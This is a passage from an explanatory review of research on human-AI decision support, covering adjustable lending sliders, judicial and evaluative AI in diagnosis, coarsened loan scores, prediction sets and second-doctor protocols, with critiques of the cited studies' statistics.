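Being able to adjust recommendations may also make people follow them more closely. Westphal, Vössing and colleagues (2023), in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, ran three experiments in which some users could adjust an AI system's recommendations. These users reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it, and they complied more with its recommendations.

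In the same experiments, explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, and their usefulness depended on how well the person could handle complex tasks. Westphal and colleagues warn that a badly fitted explanation may reduce both trust and compliance. As in the bicycle experiment, letting people adjust the system's output was a more dependable way to get them to accept the system than explaining it.

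Because it increases compliance, letting people adjust the AI's output can reduce their actual influence. An officer who changes very few scores because he is free to change them all depends more on the system than a colleague who distrusts it because he can't change any. The first officer may still feel more in control, but trust and compliance don't show whether he does.

A recent experiment on hiring makes it even harder to treat acceptance as a sign of perceived control. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people, with an average age of about 30, to imagine leading a team with a vacancy. For each of three applicants, participants rated how well the person fitted the job, saw a recommendation and then rated the person again. The researchers used the two ratings to calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far people move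 toward a recommendation.

| What participants were told | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation | 0.06 |
| The AI made it after the participant had set its priorities | 0.30 |
| A colleague made it with help from the AI | 0.25 |
| The AI made it and an experienced colleague had verified it | 0.33 |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. This does not show that checking by a colleague works better than direct control, because the two differed by just 0.03. The comparison with direct control narrowly missed a strict threshold, and the comparison with verification narrowly passed it. (The reported degrees of freedom also imply 187 participants, not 181, which matters a little when a result is this close.)

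Like the fake sliders in the earlier studies, the priorities that participants set had no effect, because Zysk and colleagues had written all the recommendations in advance. Participants in every group could freely change their final ratings, so the baseline group already had full outcome control. Zysk and colleagues point out that Westphal and colleagues used a similar arrangement as their high-control condition. The experiment added an apparent form of process control, whose effect on uptake remains uncertain.

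Verification gave participants no more control, since somebody else had checked the advice before they saw it. But it increased the weight they gave the AI by about as much as setting the priorities did. People may follow a system because they feel in charge of it or because they think a competent person has already checked it. Weight of advice does not show which reason applies, and Zysk and colleagues did not ask participants which was true of them. The fictional applicants also had no correct ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether participants were right to follow the advice more.

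### Lenders with a slider

Professionals often have information that a model lacks, but none of the participants in the forecasting experiments did. Costello, Down and Mehta tested the value of this information in a field experiment, which they reported in *Machine + Man* (2019) and published the following year as *Machine plus man*.

The 428 lenders in the experiment were companies that sell goods and let their customers pay later, such as a flour mill that gives a baker 30 days to pay. All of them used Credit2B, a credit-scoring service. Its neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line, the most that the lender should let the customer owe. Employees at many of these companies had to file the service's report before approving credit, and their employers limited how far they could depart from it.

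At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider, initially set to the recommended credit line. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. If the service recommended €5,000 for the baker, the mill's credit manager could move the slider to €7,000 because he knew her street had reopened. The report would then show his figure, so he could act on his judgement and still meet his employer's paperwork rules. The slider therefore gave lenders more practical authority to depart from the model, as well as a control they could adjust.

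The gap between what lenders lent and what the model recommended grew by 18 per cent more in the slider group than in the other. The slider group's total lending did not change noticeably. Its lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases, which moved credit towards customers whom the model rated as riskier.

These customers paid better than the model had predicted. Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Loans were also less likely to go to a debt collection agency. Costello and colleagues count any loan that went from current to up to 30 days late as a default, so the result is mainly evidence about late payment over a short period, and weaker evidence about whether customers eventually paid.

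The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least information. For listed companies and for private companies on social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. Costello and colleagues also found that lenders were more likely to have written comments about the customers for whom they changed the model's output most. One such comment recorded that a customer, grateful for the lender's generous terms, had promised to pay eventually. These findings fit the idea that the slider helped when lenders had information the model lacked.

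The slider helped in some cases, but customers who borrowed from many lenders repaid less reliably when their lender had one, perhaps because lenders used it to offer generous credit and win business from competitors. Orders rose by 68 per cent more in the slider group, which may have made the extra risk worthwhile, though the data do not show which customers placed them. So whether adjustment made these decisions worse depends on whether they are judged by late payments or profit.

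There are other reasons for caution. Costello and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance, and one of them served on the scoring company's advisory board. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They report that the model predicted payment 30 per cent better than the models of large competitors, but do not give its accuracy as a simple percentage. The lenders without a slider could also depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not show how well the model would have done by itself.

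Costello and colleagues did not measure perceived control either. In a survey before the experiment, the 14 per cent of lenders who replied rated their satisfaction with the scores at 7.2 out of 10 on average. Some said they wanted the system to account for their relationship with a customer. The researchers did not repeat the survey to see whether the slider satisfied this wish, so the study with the best evidence on results has no data on how lenders felt about the slider.

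### What the expert knows and how far she can move

The size of an adjustment matters, as does the knowledge behind it. An adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the model's error. The table shows the effect of adjusting two forecasts, one off by 4 percentiles and the other by 30.

| Model's error | After moving 2 the right way | After moving 2 the wrong way | After moving 10 the right way | After moving 10 the wrong way |
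|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 | 32 | 20 | 40 |

Adjusting a forecast by 10 in either direction makes it worse when the model is nearly right. The same adjustment can help a lot when the model is badly wrong, while an adjustment of 2 hardly matters. Large adjustments are therefore valuable for people who can tell which forecasts are badly wrong, and risky for everyone else. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not tell, and it seems that most of the people who adjusted freely in Dietvorst and colleagues' research could not either. They saw only the facts that the model had already used. A tight limit is a sensible safeguard for people in this position.

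Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help forecasters who have important information that the algorithm lacks, and they call for research with professionals. The slider experiment supports them on the value of such information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also supports them. It studied loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, who decided on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits, beyond what the AI contributed, when decisions drew on more soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

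A tight limit can also prevent an expert from changing the decision, yet leave the system no less attractive to her. Suppose the baker's true risk of default is 7 per cent, the system estimates 11, and the bank refuses any loan with an estimate above 8. An officer who may move the estimate by up to 2 points can lower it to 9, which is closer to the truth, but the bank will still refuse the loan. With this limit, officers can only change the outcome for applicants whose estimates are within 2 points of the cut-off.

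If loan officers respond as the participants in the test-score experiments did, they would like this slider nearly as much as one that moves 10 points. A bank that judged the slider by how much officers liked it would have no reason to widen its range, even though the slider prevents them from using what they know when the model is most wrong. As a compromise, the bank could keep a tight limit on routine adjustments but let an officer exceed it when he records a specific fact the model lacks, such as the roadworks. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

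## Giving experts competing arguments instead of one answer

A loan officer who adjusts a system's estimate with a slider still starts from that estimate. Some researchers want to remove that starting point, so their systems supply arguments, evidence or similar past cases and leave the decision to the expert.

In *A Frictional Design Approach*, Fregosi and Cabitza describe a version they call judicial AI, after the judge who hears both sides. They worry that people who get a single answer may accept it uncritically and come to see themselves as merely carrying out the system's decisions. People who choose between two well-argued answers have to compare them, which should keep them alert and make the choice feel like their own. Judicial AI is a type of frictional AI, which deliberately makes decisions a little harder so that people think about them. Cognitive forcing has the same aim, but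 usually shows people the AI's answer in the end.

### One patient under three designs

Suppose a 62-year-old man arrives at hospital with a cough, a fever, a swollen calf and pain when he breathes in. He took a long flight three days ago. The physician suspects either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

Under the traditional design, the system recommends a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism and cites the patient's flight and swollen calf. The physician can accept or override this, but she has to think of the reasons to suspect pneumonia herself.

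Fregosi and colleagues compare this with two judicial designs. In the Alternative design, one system shows both diagnoses side by side. It lists the flight and the calf as evidence for an embolism and the cough and the fever as evidence for pneumonia, without indicating which diagnosis is more likely. In the Antagonist design, the physician sees two separate systems, each presenting the case for one diagnosis.

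In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi expects people to respond differently to the two judicial designs, even if the words on the screen are identical. Two systems that disagree resemble two colleagues who disagree, while one system that supports both answers may just look confused.

The physician has the same formal authority under all three designs. Under the judicial ones, she probably feels freer because she has no recommendation to override, and the screen shows an argument for whichever diagnosis she picks. The AI can still influence her if one argument is better written than the other, and she may find this harder to notice than an open recommendation. Researchers will also find this influence harder to measure, because they cannot use the switch rate when the AI gives no answer for her to switch to. They can only record her first judgement and see whether she changes it.

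### Two studies of spine X-rays

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) first asked whether doctors diagnose less accurately without a recommendation, and then whether judicial AI preserves agency. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. The doctors first recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it. They then saw two activation maps, one highlighting the parts of the image that supported "fracture" and the other the parts that supported "no fracture", and could revise their answers.

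Overall accuracy did not fall, and experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases (p = .045). Confidence also rose, particularly on complex cases (p = .034). Less experienced doctors became modestly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

The statistics leave some doubt about how strong these results are. Fregosi later put the gain among experienced doctors at 0.99 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.47. An interval that far from zero would normally mean a p-value well below .001, so the interval and the p-value of .045 probably come from different tests. She also writes that 57 per cent of participants rated the support as useful, significantly more than half (p = .015). But 57 per cent of 16 participants is about nine people, which is too few to give that p-value, so the test presumably treated all 288 ratings as independent.

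The study had no comparison group that saw just one recommendation or simply looked at the X-rays again, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Because the system made no recommendations, nobody can compare its accuracy with the doctors' in the usual way.

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that judicial AI may help preserve a sense of agency, but they report results only for accuracy, confidence and usefulness. The study therefore supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about agency.

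In an earlier experiment, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024, *Never tell me the odds*) gave doctors past cases instead of maps. Sixteen orthopaedists (ten specialists and six residents) looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. After a doctor recorded an answer, the system retrieved three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's answer, and one had the opposite diagnosis.

The doctors corrected 11 of their 61 mistakes and abandoned 5 of their 227 correct answers. Accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The doctors changed under 6 per cent of their answers, so they had nearly all of the influence on the final diagnoses. In the earlier spine X-ray study in which the AI gave its own diagnosis, orthopaedists changed 24 per cent of their answers. The cases and doctors differed, but the lower rate here may be partly because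 two of the three examples always supported the doctor's first answer.

Residents found the examples more useful than specialists did, but six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did. The residents had less room to improve, since they started at 83 per cent accuracy and the specialists at 76. Still, a hospital that used the ratings to decide who gets the tool would give it to the doctors it helped least. The researchers also estimate that the tool prevented one mistake in every six diagnoses by specialists. This can't be right, because the specialists made 180 diagnoses and the whole group corrected only 11 mistakes, so the rate was at best one in 16. This study did not measure perceived control either.

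### Two arguments against one recommendation

The follow-up by Fregosi and colleagues is designed to measure agency directly with their 22-item scale. They planned to recruit at least 50 medical students and clinicians in Milan. Each participant judges ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, seeing the AI's output before choosing between two diagnoses. The first five cases come with a single recommendation and the other five with two arguments. A random half get both arguments from one system, and the rest get one from each of two systems.

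Fregosi expects the two arguments to produce a stronger sense of agency but the single recommendation to produce higher diagnostic accuracy. The researchers set the recommendation to be right 80 per cent of the time, so a participant who always follows it gets four of the five cases right. Two equally persuasive arguments don't indicate which diagnosis is correct, so a participant who knows nothing useful about the cases would get 2.5 right on average. Experts will do better, but only by using what they know or can work out from the arguments.

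Any difference in agency is hard to interpret because participants all judge the single-recommendation cases first. By the time they reach the cases with two arguments, they have had practice and may be tired. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this. The cases also come in a fixed order, so the same five always have two arguments. If those five are easier, participants may feel more in control for that reason alone.

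The questionnaire is another complication, because seven of its statements mention the system's advice, recommendations or suggestions. Participants may answer these differently simply because a judicial system gives no recommendations. The comparison between one system and two is much less confounded, because both groups see the same cases in the same order.

An experiment that Fregosi and Cabitza had planned in 2024 avoids the problem of order by randomly assigning each participant to only one type of AI support. Participants decide whether each of 30 sentences from social media is hate speech, and then see either the AI's classification or an argument for each side. Half of those who see arguments get them in swapped positions, in case people favour whatever is on the left. Afterwards, participants answer questions about agency and responsibility.

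Neither experiment seems to have led to published results yet, so the claim that judicial AI makes experts feel more in control is still a hypothesis.

### Evidence for and against each answer

A related design, evaluative AI, lets the user choose a possible answer and see the evidence for and against it, whereas a judicial system presents only the best case for each answer. Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI in 2023, argued that it would help people keep their sense of control over the decision.

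Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system around a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a finding and a diagnosis, it is

weight of evidence = ln [P(finding, given the diagnosis) ÷ P(finding, given any other diagnosis)].

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with an embolism have a swollen calf, compared with 5 per cent of similar patients without one. A swollen calf then has a weight of ln 6, or about 1.8. If fever occurs in 15 per cent of those with an embolism and 45 per cent of those without, its weight is ln ⅓, or about −1.1. If the two findings are independent within each group, their weights add up to about 0.7, so together they double the odds of an embolism. If the physician started at odds of 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance, her odds should now be 1 to 2, or about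 33 per cent.

Suppose the man mentions that he hurt his calf playing football. The physician can disregard the calf, which leaves only the fever, and the odds of embolism fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8 per cent. A bare recommendation of "embolism" would not have shown her how much the diagnosis depended on the calf. Le and colleagues' model lets the user make this kind of adjustment by giving each piece of evidence more or less importance.

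In a test of the approach, 302 lay people recruited online judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants did not know that the AI model was right about only six of the houses. One group saw the model's answer with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
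|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices agreed with the model 22 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For people given a recommendation, the gap was 8 points. The evidence therefore seems to have helped people tell good answers from bad ones, rather than just making them more sceptical. They also took no longer than people given a recommendation.

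The benefit would probably be smaller with a better model. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on all three prices made people reject 6.6 per cent more of the model's right answers and accept 20.6 per cent fewer of its wrong ones (both in percentage points). If those figures held for a model with accuracy A, the extra mistakes would cancel out the mistakes avoided when

A × 6.6 = (1 − A) × 20.6,

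which gives an A of about 76 per cent. With a more accurate model, people would do better with the recommendation. Even this is generous to the evidence, since it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong price went on to pick the right one. People might of course behave differently with a better model.

Le and colleagues measured accuracy, reliance and time, but not whether participants felt in control.

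### Helping before the diagnosis

AI can also leave the decision to the expert by helping with the work that comes before it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this for sepsis in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and doctors often have to act on it before the important test results arrive.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse from one hospital whose record system calculates a sepsis risk score and issues an alert when the score is high. All six had come to ignore its predictions. Alerts often arrived hours after treatment had begun, many were false, and staff had to respond to them anyway. The researchers think a deeper problem was that the system addressed only the final question, whether the patient had sepsis. The clinicians regarded that question as theirs to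 answer and experienced the system as a competitor.

The researchers' prototype, SepsisLab, forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the forecast is. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. Before ordering a blood test, a doctor can click on it and see how far the range would probably narrow. On old hospital records, the recommended tests raised the model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.89, almost the 0.90 it reached with every result available. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.)

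The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten past patients for about half an hour and liked it. Two said it eased the feeling of competing with the AI or being replaced by it. One was happy to take requests from the model: "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs."

These comments reflect perceived control more directly than the trust ratings in most studies, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure it with a scale or test whether anyone diagnosed sepsis better. The six participants' own complaints had shaped the prototype, so they were likely to approve of it. SepsisLab also gave earlier predictions and clearer explanations, and it still displayed a risk score, so the interviews can't show how much of the relief came from moving the AI's help away from the final decision.

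Moving the AI's help to an earlier step also moves its influence there. If a doctor orders whichever tests the model recommends, its recommendations determine what evidence she sees. She may then make the diagnosis by herself, and feel that she did, without considering what other tests would have shown.

### Do reasons make people feel more in control?

All of these designs give the expert more to read, on the assumption that reasons help people decide for themselves. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasons affect perceived control. The study randomly assigned 557 business students to see AI recommendations with either a brief statement or six to eight detailed reasons. After each scenario, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including "I would have control over the final outcome" and "I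 would feel independent in making this choice".

Students who saw detailed reasons gave an average rating of 3.73, compared with 3.84 for those who saw a brief statement. This difference of 0.19 standard deviations means that a random student from the brief group would give a higher rating than one from the detailed group about 55 per cent of the time. The averages imply an overall p-value of about .02, and the difference was significant in two of the six scenarios for which the researchers report tests. When students rated their autonomy in working with AI at the end, the two groups' averages were nearly identical, at 3.38 and 3.37.

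The effect is therefore small and may not outlast the decision. The students were not experts and only imagined making the decisions, which had no right answers. The scale measured perceived control directly, but it also covered responsibility and whether the decision reflected the student's values.

Margondai and colleagues put more emphasis on differences between people, and suggest adapting explanations to the user's personality. Students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity, gave slightly higher ratings with detailed reasons (3.95 against 3.89), while the others gave lower ones (3.64 against 3.80). But a rough calculation from the averages gives this contrast a p-value of about .03, and the researchers examined 11 characteristics of the students and scenarios, so chance could easily produce one such result.

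*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a preprint also from 2026, reports contrasting results. Participants used a simulated self-driving car, and the researchers measured both intentional binding and participants' reported feeling of control. Participants felt less in control when the AI drove. Explanations partly restored the feeling, especially when they combined "proximal" and "distal" reasons, presumably the immediate reason for a manoeuvre and its wider purpose. Explanations helped less when the car did something other than what participants had said they wanted.

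The two results may be compatible. Someone in a self-driving car has already handed over control, and reasons help her predict what will happen next. The students were still making the decision themselves, and the reasons they saw all supported one answer. Explanations might then increase perceived control when an AI acts for people and slightly reduce it when an AI advises them. This is a guess, since the studies differ in nearly everything else. If it is right, loan officers and physicians would probably react more like the students, because they also make the decision themselves.

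It is also unclear why detailed reasons would reduce perceived control. Margondai (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, proposes a mathematical model in which information adds to people's mental load and the load affects their autonomy. The paper offers no new evidence for this theory, and the experiment with students does not support it very well. If load were the cause, the effect should be larger in complex decisions, but it was about the same as in routine ones. A simpler possibility, which Margondai and colleagues also raise, is that people find it hard to disagree with a recommendation that comes with so many reasons.

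These explanations predict opposite effects of judicial AI. If mental load is the problem, experts should feel less in control, because two sets of arguments take more work to read than one. If the problem is pressure, they should feel more in control, because the arguments no longer all support the same answer. A researcher could test this by giving some experts eight reasons for one diagnosis and others four reasons for each of two diagnoses.

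Contrasts may also be useful within a single explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that explain why they did one thing rather than another. He found some evidence that people preferred these explanations and trusted the agent more after reading them, but in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. He measured trust and perceived understanding, not perceived control.

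### Extra work and persuasive mistakes

Competing arguments take time to read, and hospital staff may not have that time. One physician in the sepsis study said that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, and another warned against showing too much information at once. Participants in the house-price experiment took no extra time, but they had no other tasks to handle.

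A more serious difficulty is that at least one of two rival arguments supports a wrong answer. Fregosi describes the arguments in a judicial system as persuasive but not necessarily factual, and Fregosi and Cabitza acknowledge that the argument for the wrong answer may be more convincing. This happened with one of the houses Le and colleagues used. All the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one, so every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high.

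Experienced doctors can check an argument against what they know, while novices may have to go by how good it sounds. This could explain why novices gained less from the activation maps. Cabitza and colleagues suggest instead that comparing two opposing maps took novices too much mental effort. If so, more time or simpler maps should help. But if novices can't tell which argument is better, extra time will do little, and they may be better off with a recommendation from an accurate system.

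Persuasive mistakes also complicate the case that judicial AI protects agency. If the physician in the example follows a wrong recommendation, she can at least see afterwards that she relied on the system. But if she is persuaded by a polished, mistaken argument for pneumonia, she may feel fully responsible for the choice because she weighed both sides and made it herself. A magician's spectator similarly feels that she freely picked the card she was steered towards.

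## Limiting what experts see or may choose

Some designers try to make decisions more accurate by limiting the expert's role, rather than by giving her competing arguments to consider. They might reduce the AI's score to a yes or no, restrict the answers she can give, or hide the AI's answer from her and let a colleague settle any disagreement. Two research groups have tested this last arrangement under different names.

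### Turning the score into a yes or no

A bank's AI system could tell a loan officer that an applicant has a 55 per cent chance of repaying, or only that the chance is above 50 per cent. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that officers can make better decisions with the vaguer message, because they combine the AI's score with their own judgement badly. A perfectly rational officer would never do better with the vaguer message.

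Suppose an officer reads two applications and thinks each applicant has a 40 per cent chance of repaying. The AI, which has better information, gives the first 55 per cent and the second 95. The officer gives the AI too little weight, so he approves the second loan but refuses the first. If the screen instead shows only "above 50" for both, he knows that such applicants usually repay, which may be enough for him to approve both. But the vaguer message can also do harm. If he had given the second applicant only a 20 per cent chance, a score of 95 might have persuaded him to approve the loan, but "above 50" would not have.

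The benefit depends on where the threshold is. Dreyfuss and Hoong put it at the point where a bank with nothing but the AI's score would be indifferent between approving and refusing. If p is the chance of repayment, G the gain from a good loan and L the loss on a bad one, approval pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L ÷ (G + L).

When G and L are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The bank in the bakery example refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 8 per cent, so its threshold is a 92 per cent chance of repayment. That threshold makes sense if a bad loan costs the bank 11.5 times what a good one earns. The bank would refuse the baker, whose chance of repayment is 89 per cent.

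Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that this is close to the best single threshold if a small shift in the threshold would not greatly change when officers follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it are fairly typical. They do not prove that a yes-or-no signal beats the full score, because that depends on how officers use each one.

The researchers recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. A decision was correct if the participant approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or refused one that the borrower did not. In about four fifths of cases, participants estimated the applicant's chance of repaying before they saw any AI signal, so the protocol was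 largely human-first.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |
| The full score | 69.8% |

Only the threshold derived from the theory clearly helped. It outperformed the full score by 4.0 points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications. The reported standard error puts the adjusted advantage between about 0.2 and 5.6 points, so it could be very small. Specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster than with the full score, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

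The AI alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time, 8 points more than the specialists achieved in even the best condition. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. It had used every fact they saw, and their own estimates did not improve on its score. Any departure from the AI's answer therefore lowered expected accuracy, and the thresholded signal made the specialists more accurate by making departures rarer, which reduced their actual influence. They generally followed the signal when their own estimate was between 40 and 90 per cent, and their own judgement outside that range.

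The result therefore gives little evidence about an officer who knows about the roadworks outside the bakery. He may even be worse off with a thresholded signal, because he can't see whether the baker missed the limit by 3 points or by 50, so he can't judge whether the roadworks are enough to change the answer. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview with the applicant. They also report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarser signals when online participants checked facts.

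### What loan specialists would pay for less information

At the end of the experiment, the 149 specialists chose what help they would like. The full score was chosen by 69, a yes-or-no signal with a threshold of their own by 45, and no AI by 35. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that more than half preferred less than full information, though the full score was still the most popular option.

The researchers also measured how much of the 10-cent bonus people would give up for each kind of help.

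| Chosen help | Would pay for a yes or no | Would pay for the full score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Yes or no | 3.8 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Full score | 3.1 cents | 2.5 cents |

In the last row, specialists who chose the full score were, oddly, willing to pay more on average for the yes-or-no answer they had turned down. Either the payment question confused some of them or their preferences were weak, so the amounts are only a rough guide to what lenders want.

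Many specialists said they would like a threshold above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders learn to pick out clearly good applicants. But specialists who saw whether the score was above 70 did no better than those who saw no AI output. If a bank let its officers set the threshold, they might feel more in control but lose the gain in accuracy.

Specialists who saw the thresholded signal kept their formal authority to approve or refuse any loan, and they knew the threshold and the AI's record. Dreyfuss and Hoong report accuracy, time and willingness to pay, but no measure of perceived control. Willingness to pay is a poor substitute, since a specialist might buy the simpler signal to save effort, to earn more bonuses or to feel freer to decide. Seeing "above 50" might put less pressure on a specialist than a precise figure does, or it might feel more like an instruction.

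### A different threshold for each officer

Specialists vary in how much they trust the AI. Compared with seeing no AI output, men gained 9.5 points from the threshold of 50, while women gained 2.6. Specialists who thought they had little information that the AI lacked gained 7.4 points, and the others gained 4.2. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated each specialist's decision habits from past answers and calculated which of the three thresholds would suit each person best. Their model assigned 55 per cent of the specialists to the threshold of 50, 30 per cent to 70 and 15 per cent to 30.

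It predicts that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. The prediction is based on ten decisions per person under each condition, so it needs a test. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered one, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, with 200 to 300 loan staff. In the first stage, everyone works under all five conditions. In the second, half get a personal threshold, a quarter get the general threshold of 50, and a quarter get whichever arrangement did best, or second best, in the first stage. The researchers planned to finish in June 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

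Personal thresholds may affect an officer's sense of control in a way that a common threshold would not. If an applicant has a 60 per cent chance of repaying, the bank might tell one officer that the chance is above 50 per cent and another that it is below 70. Both messages are true, but the bank chose each one to offset that officer's habits. An officer who discovered this might well feel that the bank was steering him, though he would have the same right to decide as before.

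### Making experts choose from a short list

When there are more than two possible answers, the system can offer a prediction set, a short list that contains the right answer with a probability fixed in advance. The most common way to build one is conformal prediction.

Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the correct diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the AI did not learn from. For each patient, it notes the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds the ninetieth, which is 12 per cent. For new patients, the AI lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 12 per cent.

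For a new patient with chest pain, the AI gives these probabilities.

| Diagnosis | Probability | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46% | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 27% | Yes |
| Heart failure | 14% | Yes |
| Pleurisy | 8% | No |
| Broken rib | 5% | No |

The hospital uses the ninetieth of 99 because a new patient is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of those positions put the right diagnosis on the list. This guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the old ones. It is also an average across all patients, so the lists may miss a rare disease in much more than 10 per cent of the patients who have it.

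The list gets shorter as the AI becomes more certain, so a physician who must choose from it has fewer options. If the AI gives pneumonia a probability of 95 per cent, the list contains only pneumonia and she has nothing to decide. The hospital can lengthen the lists by raising the target above 90 per cent, but a list of every possible diagnosis would not be useful.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) tested whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the list. The 2,751 participants identified objects in photographs that the researchers had made hard to recognise. Participants who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also choose other answers.

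The researchers also wanted to find the best length for the lists without assuming anything about how people choose. They reasoned that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would presumably also pick it from a shorter list that still contained it. Each answer therefore provides information about several list lengths at once, so the system can find a good length from far fewer answers than if it tried each length separately.

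An extra option can make people less accurate, as an invented example shows. A physician sees 1,000 patients, and the list contains the right diagnosis for 900 of them. She is allowed to choose a diagnosis that isn't on the list, and does so for 100 patients. For 30 of these patients, the right diagnosis is missing from the list, and she finds it in 20 cases. For the other 70, the right diagnosis is on the list, and she would have chosen it in 50 cases if she had been limited to the list. She therefore makes 30 fewer correct diagnoses than she would have made under that limit.

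Choosing an answer outside the list helps only if an expert can tell when the right answer is missing. Someone looking at a distorted photograph has little to go on beyond the image the AI has already analysed, but a physician who has examined the patient may notice a bruise over the ribs that nobody entered in the record. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez call the people in such systems experts, but this experiment tested everyday object recognition, so its results may not apply to medicine or lending.

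Compulsory lists take away part of the expert's formal authority. If a broken rib is not on the list, a physician who is sure that the patient has one cannot record it and must sign a diagnosis she believes is wrong. When the list is optional, she keeps the authority to give any answer. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that limiting people's agency, by which they mean the freedom to choose an answer, improves performance. This finding concerns accuracy, not how much control people felt.

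A list might still feel less constraining than a single recommendation, because the physician picks the diagnosis herself, for example from pneumonia, embolism and heart failure. She would probably lose that feeling if many of the lists contained only one diagnosis.

### Calling a second doctor without showing either the AI's answer

Experts cannot misuse advice they never see. In the displacement protocol that Cabitza and colleagues studied, a second doctor settles any disagreement between the first doctor and the AI, and neither doctor sees the AI's answer.

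The researchers compared this with other protocols in four studies of diagnosis. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

| | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | up to 90 |
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
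| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor settles disagreements (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The studies seem to overlap with the four that Campagner and colleagues analysed, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

The result in the last row comes from a simulation, and no doctors worked under that arrangement. A computer picked a doctor and a case at random and compared the doctor's recorded first answer with the AI's. If the two differed, it picked another doctor's recorded answer to the same case and treated that as final. It repeated this many times and counted the correct results. The figures for the AI-first and human-first protocols come from answers that doctors gave while using those protocols.

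The formula for human-first protocols in the bakery example also works here with one change. When the first doctor and the AI disagree, everything depends on the second doctor, whose chance of being right is roughly the accuracy of a doctor alone. With H for that accuracy and A for the AI's,

team accuracy = H × A + H × [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A].

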